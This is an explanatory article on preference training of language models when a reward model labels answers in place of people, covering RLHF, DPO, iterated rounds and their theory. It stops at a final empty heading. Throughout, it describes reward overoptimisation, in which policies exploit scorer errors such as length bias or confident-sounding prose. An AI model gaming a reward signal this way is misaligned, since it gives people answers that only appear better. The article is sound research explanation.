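# Preference training when a reward model labels the data in place of people

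## What is preference training, and where does a reward model take over from people?

Preference training adjusts a language model using comparisons between answers. People choose the better of two replies to the same prompt, and training makes replies like the chosen one more likely. Developers usually apply it late, to a model that can already predict text and imitate example answers. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In most versions, people make only some of the judgements, and a second model trained on their choices makes the rest.

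### From one comparison to a trained model

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained models at OpenAI to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, someone with two jobs explains that she forgot to give one boss her schedule from the other job, so she has no shifts this week and wants to make amends. One model's summary is accurate, but another's contains the false claim that she was scheduled for the wrong week. Human raters gave the accurate summary 5 out of 7 overall and the other 3.

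For training, labellers see a pair of summaries and pick one instead of scoring each. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) explains that people struggle to give accurate absolute ratings and find it easier to choose between two options. Stiennon and colleagues released a dataset of 64,832 such comparisons.

A reward model turns these choices into a score for any single answer. It is typically a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs one number. Fitting it requires an assumption about how scores relate to choices, and the usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

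P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B)))

Suppose the accurate summary scores 1.5 and the wrong-week summary 0.5. The exponentials are 4.48 and 1.65, so the probability is 4.48 / 6.13, or 0.73, and about 73 labellers in 100 should pick the accurate one. The probability depends only on the gap between the scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 also give 0.73. A gap of zero gives 0.50 and a gap of three gives 0.95. Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of −ln(p), where p is the probability the formula gave to the labeller's actual choice. Here the loss is 0.31 if the labeller picked the accurate summary and 1.31 if she picked the other.

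In InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, the reward model takes over from people in the last stage of training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors supplied the human data. To train the reward model, they ranked between four and nine answers per prompt, on 33,000 prompts. The last stage used 31,000 prompts and no human labels. In that stage, the model being trained writes an answer, the reward model scores it without a person having to read it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely.

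The model being trained is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning. Here it means a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x.

### The penalty for moving away

Developers rarely let the policy chase the score alone. They subtract a penalty for distance from a reference model, normally the policy as it stood before this stage. The quantity to maximise is

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

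where π_ref is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence is the average, over the policy's own answers, of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). An answer that has become ten times as probable as it was under the reference model contributes ln 10, about 2.3, so with β at 0.1 it loses 0.23 points of reward. Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the term: it discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer, and it keeps answers near those in the reward model's training data.

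The objective has an exact solution, in which the policy is proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β). Suppose two answers are equally probable under the reference model, but one scores a point higher. The optimal policy produces the higher-scoring answer 2.7 times as often as the other when β is 1, and about 22,000 times as often when β is 0.1. With a weak penalty, a modest scoring error is therefore enough to make the policy choose the wrong answer almost every time.

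The choice of reference model also matters when training runs over several rounds. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that measuring divergence from the previous round's policy instead of the original model effectively weakens the penalty. Each round may take a small step while the total distance from the original model keeps growing.

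### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to skip the separate reward model. Their method, DPO, starts from the exact solution above and turns it round, so that the reward appears as a function of the policy:

r(x, y) = β ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β ln Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt, and computing it is impractical. But the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two scores for the same prompt. Z(x) is identical in both, so it cancels. What remains is a loss that depends only on the policy, the reference model and the labelled pairs:

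loss = −ln σ( β ln(π(chosen) / π_ref(chosen)) − β ln(π(rejected) / π_ref(rejected)) )

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which is the Bradley–Terry probability for a gap of z. Minimising the loss raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one, with most weight on pairs that the current policy orders wrongly. The quantity β ln(π/π_ref) acts as an implicit reward that can score any answer without a separately trained scorer. With β at 0.1, doubling the chosen answer's probability and halving the rejected one's opens a gap of only 0.14, equivalent to a 53% preference, so training keeps widening the gap long after that point.

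DPO also leaves much about the policy undetermined. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, give a toy case with three possible answers and two labels, one ranking the first answer above the second and the other ranking the second above the first. A policy that splits its probability equally between those two answers minimises the DPO loss, but so does one that always produces the third answer, which has no labels. Overoptimisation can still happen without an explicit reward model. When they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, with GPT-4 as the judge, quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. When the penalty for moving away was weak, quality often peaked within the first quarter of the data.

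The implicit reward can also serve as a labeller, though its errors differ from those of an explicit model. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds on the same data, starting from six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The implicit rewards were less accurate than the explicit models at ranking answers that had been paraphrased or translated, because they depend more on the exact words. On mathematics and code, which were new to both, the implicit rewards did as well or better.

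### Who labels the new answers

DPO specifies how a policy learns from pairs, but not where the pairs come from. PPO needs a score for each new answer, but it doesn't specify how the scorer was made either. The source of the labels is therefore a separate design choice, and it is the important one when training runs for many rounds. A round is one cycle of sampling answers from the current policy, labelling them and updating the policy. A closed loop is a series of rounds with no new human labels.

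| Arrangement | Who labels the policy's new answers | Closed loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dataset | Nobody; training reuses old pairs | No, because there are no rounds |
| Human-refreshed loop | People, in every round, with updates to the reward model | No |
| Frozen reward model | A reward model that no longer changes | Yes |
| Moving labeller | A reward model that changes during training, or the policy itself | Yes, unless new human labels drive the changes |

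The original form of DPO belongs in the top row. Its pairs often come from other models, and the data doesn't cover answers that the policy starts to produce later. Human-refreshed training is the expensive option. Anthropic used it early on for Claude, as did Meta for Llama 2. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) studied four rounds of it with simulated people. The boundary can be unclear in practice. InstructGPT's developers could repeat the cycle with comparisons on their latest policy, but most of their comparisons came from models trained only on example answers.

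In the standard closed loop, the reward model is frozen. During InstructGPT's PPO stage, for example, each batch comes from the current policy while the reward model stays the same. Dong and colleagues extended the idea to repeated rounds of DPO, using a reward model trained on public preference data because open-source groups usually cannot afford new human labels. One advantage of a frozen model is that its errors don't change, so a developer can go back and look for them. If the reward model changes during training, a mistake in one round can alter the labels in the next. *RLAnything* (2026) describes a system in which the reward model changes along with the policy. In the extreme case, the policy judges its own answers.

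### Where the scores stop meaning anything

Training in a closed loop maximises a proxy reward, an imperfect stand-in for what people want. At first the proxy reward and real quality rise together, but past some point the proxy keeps rising while quality stalls or falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) named this problem overoptimisation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, and every closed loop runs into it. Stiennon and colleagues found that human raters preferred summaries after light optimisation, but further optimisation made the summaries worse, and eventually the reward model's scores ran opposite to people's preferences. Where a person had written that a 28-year-old man would like to learn gymnastics, the overoptimised policy produced "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its summary of an unrelated post about an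 office computer also contained "stubbornly postponees". The same problem occurs in newer models and with scorers that aren't learned. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a medical policy trained against written marking criteria peaked at 31.2% on an independent measure around step 240 and then declined, while its training score climbed to 72%.

The main reason is that a reward model is trained on answers that existed when the labellers did their work, and training the policy then changes its answers. Dong and colleagues cite an Anthropic run in which the average ratio between an answer's probability under the trained policy and under the starting model exceeded exp(25), roughly 70 billion. The reward model's scores for such answers are extrapolations. Gao and colleagues give length as an example. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model will keep rewarding length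 after extra words have stopped helping. Stiennon and colleagues measured such a bias. When people improved a summary by an edit that also shortened it, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the study's larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Training also makes answers that the reward model scores too low rarer and answers that it scores too high more common, so the policy's output concentrates where the scores are too high. Average accuracy on an old test set is therefore a poor guide to how well the reward model will work as a training signal.

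Even so, failure isn't certain on every task. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a scorer that stayed accurate on a small policy's own changing answers for 100 training steps, though it always scored slightly below the truth, by 0.04 to 0.06. But 100 steps is a short run, and the questions had an answer key, which doesn't exist for taste in summaries or advice.

### Experiments with a gold reward model

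To observe overoptimisation, researchers need to measure the true preference at many points in many training runs, and paying people for those judgements is expensive. Gao and colleagues therefore replaced the people with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, and treated its scores as the true preference. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used those labels to train proxy models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised policies against the proxies while recording the gold score, which was not used in the optimisation.

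Most of the controlled evidence on closed loops comes from later versions of this design. Because true scores are easy to obtain, an experimenter can vary one thing at a time, such as the number of comparisons or the size of the proxy, and trace the whole curve. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gold score grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so more labels allow more optimisation, but with steeply diminishing returns. However, they picked the best of up to 8,192 answers already sampled from a fixed model, and left policy training and real human preferences to later work.

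The method misses some errors, and these tend to make training without people look better than it is. Gao and colleagues warn that reward models may correlate substantially with one another. If the gold and proxy models both overrate confident prose, a policy that learns to sound confident without good reason will score higher on both. The method also treats the gold model's labels as the truth, so it cannot detect cases where people choose an answer that only appears to do what they want. The gold model is itself a reward model, so it may judge poorly the strange answers that heavy optimisation produces. Some researchers check their results with a different judge. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling* repeats its main comparison with feedback from GPT-4.1 nano, which reduces the dependence on one gold model but still doesn't use human judgements.

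Labels from people are also noisier. Gao's gold model always marked the higher-scoring answer as better, whereas InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other only 72.6% of the time. Aouad and colleagues also tried drawing labels at random according to the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed a third of them. The same relationship held, though a little less closely. However, disagreement between people is not random in this way, since some of it reflects different values.

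The overall pattern probably carries over to people, because Stiennon and colleagues found the same rise and fall with human raters. The specific numbers are much less likely to. Gao and colleagues found that proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, but that figure comes from one gold model with perfectly consistent labels and is not an estimate of how many human judgements a developer needs.

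## How does a round of training on reward-model labels work, and why can it help?

A round turns a list of prompts into new training pairs without anyone reading the answers. *RLHF Workflow* documents one version in unusual detail, because Dong and colleagues released their data, code and models with it. In 2024 they ran three rounds on Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model.

### The recipe step by step

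Dong and colleagues first trained a reward model on ten pooled public preference datasets, which together hold about 849,000 pairs. People supplied the preferences for only about a third of these pairs, and GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 labelled the rest. The human-labelled third includes 93,301 pairs of Reddit comments labelled by users' votes. On RewardBench, a test of whether a scorer prefers the better of two answers, the reward model correctly ranked 99.4% of the ordinary chat pairs and 86.4% of the reasoning pairs, but only 65.1% of the hard chat pairs, where guessing would get 50%.

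The policy starts as the Llama 3 base model after fine-tuning on public example conversations. Each round then has five steps:

1. Take 20,000 new prompts.
2. Sample several answers to each prompt from the current policy, half at temperature 1.0 and half at 0.7. (A lower temperature keeps the sampling closer to the likeliest words.)
3. Score every answer with the frozen reward model.
4. Make the highest-scoring answer the chosen one and the lowest-scoring answer the rejected one, and drop the prompt if the two are identical.
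5. Run DPO for two passes over all the pairs collected so far, with the starting model as the reference model and β at 0.1.

Dong and colleagues give two figures for the number of answers per prompt. They report generating 16, which makes 320,000 answers a round, but describe pairing the best and worst of 8. Sampling 8 answers at each of two temperatures would explain the 16, though they don't confirm this. With either figure, the reward model scores far more answers than end up in pairs. A round yields at most 20,000 pairs, and the whole project at most 60,000.

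Pairing the best answer with the worst gives DPO the widest contrast among the policy's current samples. The chosen answers are also ones the policy can already produce. Picking the best of n samples is equivalent to sampling from a slightly different policy, whose KL divergence from the current one is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n. For eight samples this limit is 1.2, far below the 25 that Anthropic's run reached by the end of training.

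Each round's training continues from the previous round's policy. This halved the training time compared with starting over, and Dong and colleagues saw no loss of quality. The reference model stays fixed, so the penalty always measures the policy's total distance from the starting model.

### What three rounds achieved in 2024

The main test was AlpacaEval 2, in which GPT-4 judges a model's answers to 805 prompts against GPT-4's own. Its length-controlled version corrects for the judge's bias toward long answers.

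| Benchmark | Starting model | DPO on fixed data | Three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled win rate (%) | 10.2 | 22.5 | 31.3 |
| Arena-Hard, win rate (%) | 5.6 | 22.4 | 29.1 |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.69 | 8.17 | 8.46 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics (%) | 74.2 | 79.8 | 80.7 |
| MMLU, general knowledge (%) | 64.7 | 64.5 | 65.3 |
| HumanEval, coding (%) | 65.2 | 63.4 | 64.6 |

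The scores in the first three rows, which measure conversation quality, all rose. The academic scores stayed roughly level, apart from a gain in school mathematics, most of which DPO on fixed data had already achieved. At the time, 31.3 was a high score for such a small model. Meta's chat version of the same model scored 22.9, and the GPT-4 release of June 2023 scored 30.2.

The difference between 22.5 and 31.3 doesn't isolate the effect of the rounds. The fixed-data run used a different public dataset, with different prompts and labels, and made only one pass over it. GPT-4 labelled more than half of the reward model's training pairs and also judged the benchmark, so some of the gain may reflect GPT-4's preferences. Length bias and benchmark overfitting also affected this recipe.

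### The information puzzle

A frozen reward model contains no information about people beyond what it got from training. DPO can train a policy directly on the original comparisons, so it's odd that labels from a reward model trained on those comparisons should improve the policy more.

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, explain the problem using the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory that processing data can't increase the information it holds about its source. The reward model is trained on human judgements and then produces the new labels, so this process can lose information about people but can't add any. Sampling more answers from the policy doesn't add any either.

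They also prove that, under ideal conditions, using a reward model makes no difference to the final policy. The proof relies on the exact solution behind DPO, which gives every reward function an optimal policy and every policy an implicit reward. If the reward model and the policy can represent the same set of functions, the reward that best fits the comparisons is the implicit reward of the policy that best fits them. Optimising perfectly against that reward therefore produces the same policy as running DPO perfectly on the original pairs. Any advantage of using a reward model in practice must come from at least one of these conditions not holding.

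One such condition in Dong and colleagues' recipe is that the policy started from the Llama 3 base model, while the reward model started from Meta's chat version, which had already been through preference training. The labels could therefore pass on some of the effects of Meta's training. In experiments on summarising Reddit posts, Swamy and colleagues removed this difference by starting the policy and the reward model from the same checkpoint. They also trained both on the same pairs and used DPO as the optimiser throughout. Training on fresh, reward-labelled answers still did better.

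### Judging may be easier to learn than writing

Swamy and colleagues found most support for an explanation based on the gap between generating and verifying. For many problems in computer science, checking a proposed solution seems much easier than finding one, and something similar may be true of language. A reader can notice that a summary gets a date wrong without being able to write a good summary. If judging text is easier than writing it, a few thousand comparisons may be enough to learn a decent reward model but too few to learn a decent policy directly. Optimising against the reward model then restricts the search to policies that are optimal for some simple reward, a much smaller set than all possible policies.

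On this account, the reward model adds no information about what people prefer. It learns more from the comparisons than DPO does, and the policy then learns from its labels. "Simple" here describes the function that the reward model has to learn, not its network, which is often as large as the policy.

The same experiments gave evidence against three rival explanations: that training on fresh answers keeps the policy closer to its reference model, that sampling from the current policy makes the computation easier, and that reward models can learn from a wider range of data. Swamy and colleagues say that none of these is the full explanation, though each could still contribute.

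Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023) had reached a similar view from theory in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*. In their analysis, the number of comparisons needed depends on the complexity of the reward function, not the complexity of the language model. They point out that even small models can score politeness or sentiment accurately.

They also measured how much labels from a learned reward model are worth. A 13-billion-parameter gold model stood in for people and labelled 77,000 pairs of answers. Xiong and colleagues then trained a 3-billion-parameter policy in three ways:

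- DPO on those pairs reached a gold reward of 2.15, up from 0.27 after plain fine-tuning.
- A proxy reward model trained on the offline data labelled the policy's new answers over several steps, and the policy reached 2.59.
- A third policy began with 25,000 of the pairs and received 52,000 fresh gold labels on its own answers over three rounds. It reached 2.67 with the same total number of gold labels.

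By this measure, proxy labels delivered 85% of the improvement over DPO that fresh gold labels did. The DPO baseline was strong because the experimenters used the gold model to pick its best checkpoint. Proxy labels compared less well with gold labels when GPT-4 judged answers to 100 prompts. The policy trained on proxy labels beat DPO 37 times and lost 24 times, whereas the policy trained on fresh gold labels won 42 times and lost 13. The sample is small, but it suggests that the gold score overstates how well the proxy works. Xiong and colleagues call proxy labels a "second choice" to new human feedback, because a proxy becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the data the proxy was trained on.

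The advantage also depends on whether the reward model can represent the preferences. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) found in experiments that reward learning needed fewer samples than DPO to reach the same accuracy, but that DPO produced the better policy when the reward model had too little capacity to express the true reward.

### New labels fall on the policy's current answers

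Even an accurate reward model helps only if it scores the answers that matter, and a fixed set of pairs misses much of what the policy later writes. In the toy case from Rafailov and colleagues, a policy could satisfy the DPO loss by always giving a third answer that nobody had labelled. If a reward model scored new answers from the policy each round, it would score that third answer in the next round. If the score was low, training would make the answer rarer.

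Rounds also help the policy reach answers that it almost never gives at first. Xiong and colleagues consider sampling from the optimal policy by drawing answers from the starting model and rejecting most of them. If the best answer scores one point above a typical one and β is 0.1, this procedure would keep only about one answer in 22,000. If it goes through 11 intermediate policies, each slightly more selective than the last, it keeps about two in five at each step. The reward model contained all the preferences from the beginning, but a single batch from the starting model would almost never have included the answers it rates highest.

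Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, isolated the effect of fresh answers. They trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts, using a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model as the labeller. One version sampled and labelled new summaries in each of five rounds, while the other made five passes over the first round's pairs. Across five repetitions, the version with fresh summaries made large gains. The other levelled off early, and its quality fell after the first pass.

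Some fresh answers are more useful to label than others. Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, sampled eight answers per prompt and used the policy's implicit reward to choose which two to send to a fixed labeller. When they chose pairs with nearly equal implicit rewards, performance kept improving over several rounds, whereas random pairs brought little or no gain after the first round. Adding the 5,000 pairs with the largest reward gaps to 15,000 pairs with smaller gaps made the result worse. New labels seem to help most where the policy can't yet predict which answer the labeller will prefer.

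### How coverage improves from round to round

Kim and colleagues explain the benefit of fresh answers through coverage, or how well the sampled answers represent those of the target policy that training is meant to reach. They measure coverage with a coefficient C, based on how much answers vary in the features that affect preferences. If C is 1, the sampled answers vary at least as much as the target policy's in every respect. If C is 400, they vary only a four-hundredth as much in at least one respect, so a batch rarely contains the comparison needed to improve the policy.

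Suppose the policy after k rounds is at distance r from the target, measured in the policy's parameters. If the next batch has n labelled pairs, then, leaving out logarithmic factors,

(next distance)² ≈ constant × C(r) / n

C(r) is the worst coverage of any policy within distance r, and it is at most e^(2r). Each round brings the policy closer, which improves the coverage of the next batch, and that batch brings the policy closer still.

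A made-up example shows how quickly this can work. Suppose the starting distance is 3, so C can be as high as e⁶, about 403, and all batches are the same size, just large enough for the first to cut the distance to 2. At distance 2, C is at most 55, and the second batch brings the distance to 0.74. The third brings it to 0.21 and the fifth to 0.11. If all five batches had come from the starting model, C would have stayed at 403 and the distance would be 0.89.

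In general, learning from the starting model's answers to within a distance ε of the target takes a number of labels proportional to C/ε² in the worst case. Sampling from the current policy takes the larger of R²/ε² and C × ln(R/ε), again ignoring other logarithmic factors, where R is the greatest distance the theory allows. High precision still requires many labels, but poor initial coverage no longer multiplies the 1/ε² term.

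The proof makes strong assumptions. The policy must be a simple model that weights a fixed set of features, the target must be a policy that this model can represent, and preferences must follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Each batch must also exceed a minimum size, which is large when the starting model covers the target badly. Real language models meet these conditions only loosely, so the theory explains the direction of the effect better than it predicts its size.

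The most important assumption here is that the labeller is exact, which a frozen reward model is not. Kim and colleagues note that with an inexact labeller, the policy converges to the labeller's preferences. They state the limit explicitly for a related method, in which the policy learns from differences in reward-model scores instead of from chosen and rejected answers. One part of its error shrinks with more data and another with more rounds, but the total can't be guaranteed to fall below the reward model's own error. Coverage theory therefore explains why rounds bring a policy quickly to what the reward model prefers, but whether people prefer it too depends on how well the reward model generalises.

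### What the gain depends on

Dong and colleagues tested this dependence by repeating their three rounds with UltraRM-13B, an older and larger reward model trained on a narrower mix of data. The policy's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 31.3 to 20.7, below the 22.5 from DPO on fixed data. UltraRM-13B was right on only 62.4% of RewardBench's reasoning pairs, while their own reward model was right on 86.4%. They suggest that on coding tasks UltraRM-13B may favour answers with many comments, which look helpful but aren't.

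The training curves did not reveal the problem. A low loss shows only that the policy has learned to match its labeller's preferences, and DPO's loss was lower with UltraRM-13B, perhaps because that model's preferences were more consistent and so easier to learn.

A reward model's size seems to matter less than the quality and breadth of its original training data. Dong and colleagues cite a reward model with only 0.4 billion parameters, trained on diverse preference data. Another policy trained on its labels scored 26.4 on the same benchmark. Their own swap of reward models doesn't fully isolate the effect of the data, because UltraRM-13B also started from a weaker language model. Still, three rounds of training can't add a kind of judgement that the original labels never covered.

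The starting policy matters as well, because the reward model can only select from answers that the policy produces. Tu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Reasoning with Iterative DPO*, used reward models to pick the pairs for one round of DPO on mathematics with several models. With a reward model that scored each step of the solution, the average score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 56.7 to 62.8. Llama 3.1 8B, which started at 25.4, gained only a point.

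### How later versions differ

The biggest change since 2024 is how often the policy produces new answers. Dong and colleagues refreshed their answers three times. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) refreshed the sampling policy every 1, 5 or 10 training steps and kept the reward model frozen. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes sampling at every step as the way to run online DPO.

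Kim and colleagues kept the three rounds but sampled only two answers per prompt. The table compares the three versions and gives their length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Version | New answers | Starting model | DPO on fixed answers | DPO on fresh answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | In each of 3 rounds | 10.2 | 22.5 | 31.3 |
| Lanchantin and colleagues | Every 10 steps | 27.3 | 53.2 | 81.6 |
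| Lanchantin and colleagues | Every step | 27.3 | 53.2 | 83.1 |
| Kim and colleagues | In each of 3 rounds | 32.0 | 41.3 | 45.4 |

The rows aren't comparable with one another because the starting models, prompts and reward models differ. But the comparison within each of the two later studies is fairer than in the original recipe, because the same reward model labelled the fixed and the fresh answers. Fresh answers did better in both, by about 4 points in one and about 30 in the other. Lanchantin and colleagues also found that sampling every 10 steps did almost as well as sampling every step, and sampling less often makes training easier to run in parallel.

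The large gain in their study could partly come from preferences that the reward model shares with the GPT-4 judge. Their mathematics results don't have this problem, because a program checked each answer against a key. Accuracy on 500 problems rose from 47.4% to 53.7% with fixed answers, and to 58.9% when the sampling policy was refreshed every 100 steps. Fresh answers also help when the labels are exact, though by a smaller margin.

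Some recent versions change the labeller instead. Tu and colleagues updated their reward model in every round on about 7,500 new judgements from DeepSeek-V3, a stronger language model, so the loop gained new information without new human labels. Over three rounds, the policy's average score in mathematics rose from 56.7 to 65.8, with most of the gain in the first round, and the reward model became better at detecting wrong steps. In another experiment, they dropped the reward model and only checked final answers. After six rounds on a single graphics processor, their model averaged 48.2 on five benchmarks, while comparable reinforcement-learning systems scored between 47.0 and 48.8. This method needs an answer key, and without one, a stronger model's opinion is still a proxy for what people want.

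## How do a reward model's errors grow from one round to the next?

A frozen reward model's errors stay the same from round to round, but their effect grows as training makes the answers it overrates more common. How much it grows depends largely on whether the reference model stays fixed or is updated along with the policy.

### Fixed and moving reference models

If the starting policy π_0 is the reference model in every round, the exact solution is always π_0 × exp(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. Every round therefore has the same target, and fresh answers only help the policy get closer to it. Training usually stops short of the target in the first round, so overrated answers can still become more common in later rounds, but only up to their probability under the target.

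Now suppose that each round's policy becomes the next round's reference model. The first round ends at the same policy as before, but the second multiplies that policy by exp(r/β) again, which gives π_0 × exp(2r/β). After t rounds,

π_t(y|x) ∝ π_0(y|x) × exp(t × r(x, y)/β)

Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR* that t rounds with a penalty of β, each using the previous round's policy as the reference, produce the same policy as a single round with a penalty of β/t. Ten rounds at β = 1 therefore leave the policy as loosely tied to the starting model as one round at β = 0.1. *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) concludes that training with a moving reference eventually maximises the reward with no penalty at all.

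The ratio t/β therefore matters more than either number alone. A developer who plans five rounds with a moving reference could multiply β by five and end with the same policy that a single round at the original β would have produced.

### A worked example

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C. The reward model scores A and B correctly but gives its highest score to C, which is rare and bad.

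| Answer | Starting probability | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 1.5 | −2 |

With β = 1, each round multiplies A's probability by e (2.72), B's by 1 and C's by e^1.5 (4.48), then divides by the total. After the first round the three products are 0.815, 0.690 and 0.045, which add up to 1.550, so A's new probability is 0.53. With a moving reference, five rounds give these results:

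| Round | A | B | C | Mean proxy reward | Mean true reward | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.30 | 0.69 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 95% |
| 1 | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 89% |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.81 | 0.58 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.55 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.78 | 0.03 | 0.19 | 1.06 | 0.39 | 14% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.29 | 1.13 | 0.13 | 4% |

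The first two rounds mostly replace B with A, which is an improvement. Once B is nearly gone, training mainly shifts probability between A and C, and the reward model wrongly ranks C above A. The true reward turns negative in round 6, and C becomes the most common answer in round 7. With a fixed reference and exact optimisation, the policy would keep the values in the round 1 row.

The last column shows how often the reward model correctly ranks two different answers from the current policy. This share falls from 95% to 4%, even though the reward model never changes. The accuracy of real scorers can fall in the same way. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic checkers, cites a checker that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

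A developer who watched only the usual training statistics would miss the problem and conclude that training was settling down. The proxy reward rises in every round, and the policy changes less each time, with the KL divergence from the previous round's policy falling from 0.13 in round 1 to 0.03 in round 5.

Shu and colleagues show that, as t/β increases, the mean proxy reward rises at a rate equal to the variance of the proxy reward among the policy's current answers. A variance can't be negative, so the mean proxy reward never falls. The mean true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance of the true and proxy rewards, so it falls when that covariance is negative. In the example, the covariance is positive while most differences in score are between A and B, and negative once they are mostly between A and C, so the mean true reward rises and then falls.

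Making C rarer at the start only delays the decline. If C began at 0.0001 instead of 0.01, it would overtake A in round 17 instead of round 7. Real training uses sampled answers, however, so a rare answer may never appear. At a probability of 0.01, only about 8% of batches of eight answers would contain C.

### Why developers move the reference anyway

A moving reference makes optimisation easier. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, explain that with a fixed reference, the policy can improve much only if the penalty is weak, but a weak penalty can let training go badly wrong. They construct a case in which the starting model needs at most six attempts, on average, to produce a best answer. REINFORCE, the basic method that PPO builds on, first makes that answer exponentially rare, even while the average reward rises. Training then stalls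 for a very long time because the policy hardly ever produces the answer it should learn from.

If the latest policy becomes the reference, each round can use a strong penalty and take a small, manageable step, and the sequence of rounds can still reach the highest possible reward. Huang and colleagues note that DeepSeek's training resets the reference in this way and that the methods behind the Kimi models do so implicitly. (Resetting the reference is different from restarting the policy itself, which is an option when new human labels arrive.)

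Their theory treats the reward as the true goal. When the reward model is flawed, the guarantee of reaching the highest reward is a problem, because the rounds lead to whatever scores highest, which is C in the example above.

### Retraining on selected answers

The same accumulation happens without reinforcement learning or any explicit penalty. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) analyses a loop in which a model generates K samples, a selector picks one of them with probability proportional to exp(r), and the next model trains on the selected samples. When K is large, each round multiplies the model's distribution by exp(r) and rescales it, so t rounds give the same result as penalised reward maximisation with β = 1/t.

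Ferbach and colleagues prove three things about this loop:

- The average of exp(r) rises in every round by at least (K − 1)/K × Var(exp(r)) / exp(r*), where r* is the highest reward that the starting model can reach.
- The variance of exp(r) shrinks to zero.
- The distribution converges on the top-scoring samples, which keep their original proportions relative to one another.

The proofs assume that the reward function never changes and has an upper limit, and that each new model fits the distribution of selected samples perfectly. The third result also assumes that the starting model gives the top-scoring samples positive probability. Real models meet these conditions only approximately, and a finite training run may end well before the collapse is complete.

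Mixing in reference data prevents the collapse. Suppose each training set contains λ selected samples for every reference sample, which can be real data or output from the starting model. If λ is below 1/(K − 1), the KL divergence from the reference distribution stays at or below −ln(1 − λ(K − 1)) for any number of rounds, and the average of exp(r) still stays above its starting level. With K = 8 and λ = 0.1, selected samples make up 9% of the data and the limit is 1.2. The condition is strict, because selected samples must make up less than 1/K of the data, which is an eighth in this example.

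The loop converges on the outputs with the highest r, whether or not r matches what people want. When a reward model does the selecting instead of people, the loop converges on the outputs it scores highest, including those it scores highly by mistake. In an experiment with small images, Ferbach and colleagues selected samples by how confidently a classifier labelled them. The reward was not meant to favour any of the ten kinds of object, but the classifier was more confident about some than others, and the mix of images became steadily more uneven. When real images made up two-thirds of the training data, the mix stayed roughly even and the reward still rose before levelling off.

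The theorems also assume that the model trains only on its own output and the reference data. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, analyse two models that train partly on each other's output. The system still converges if there is enough real data, but increasing one model's share of human-selected samples can make its long-run output match its users' preferences less well.

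### Random and systematic errors

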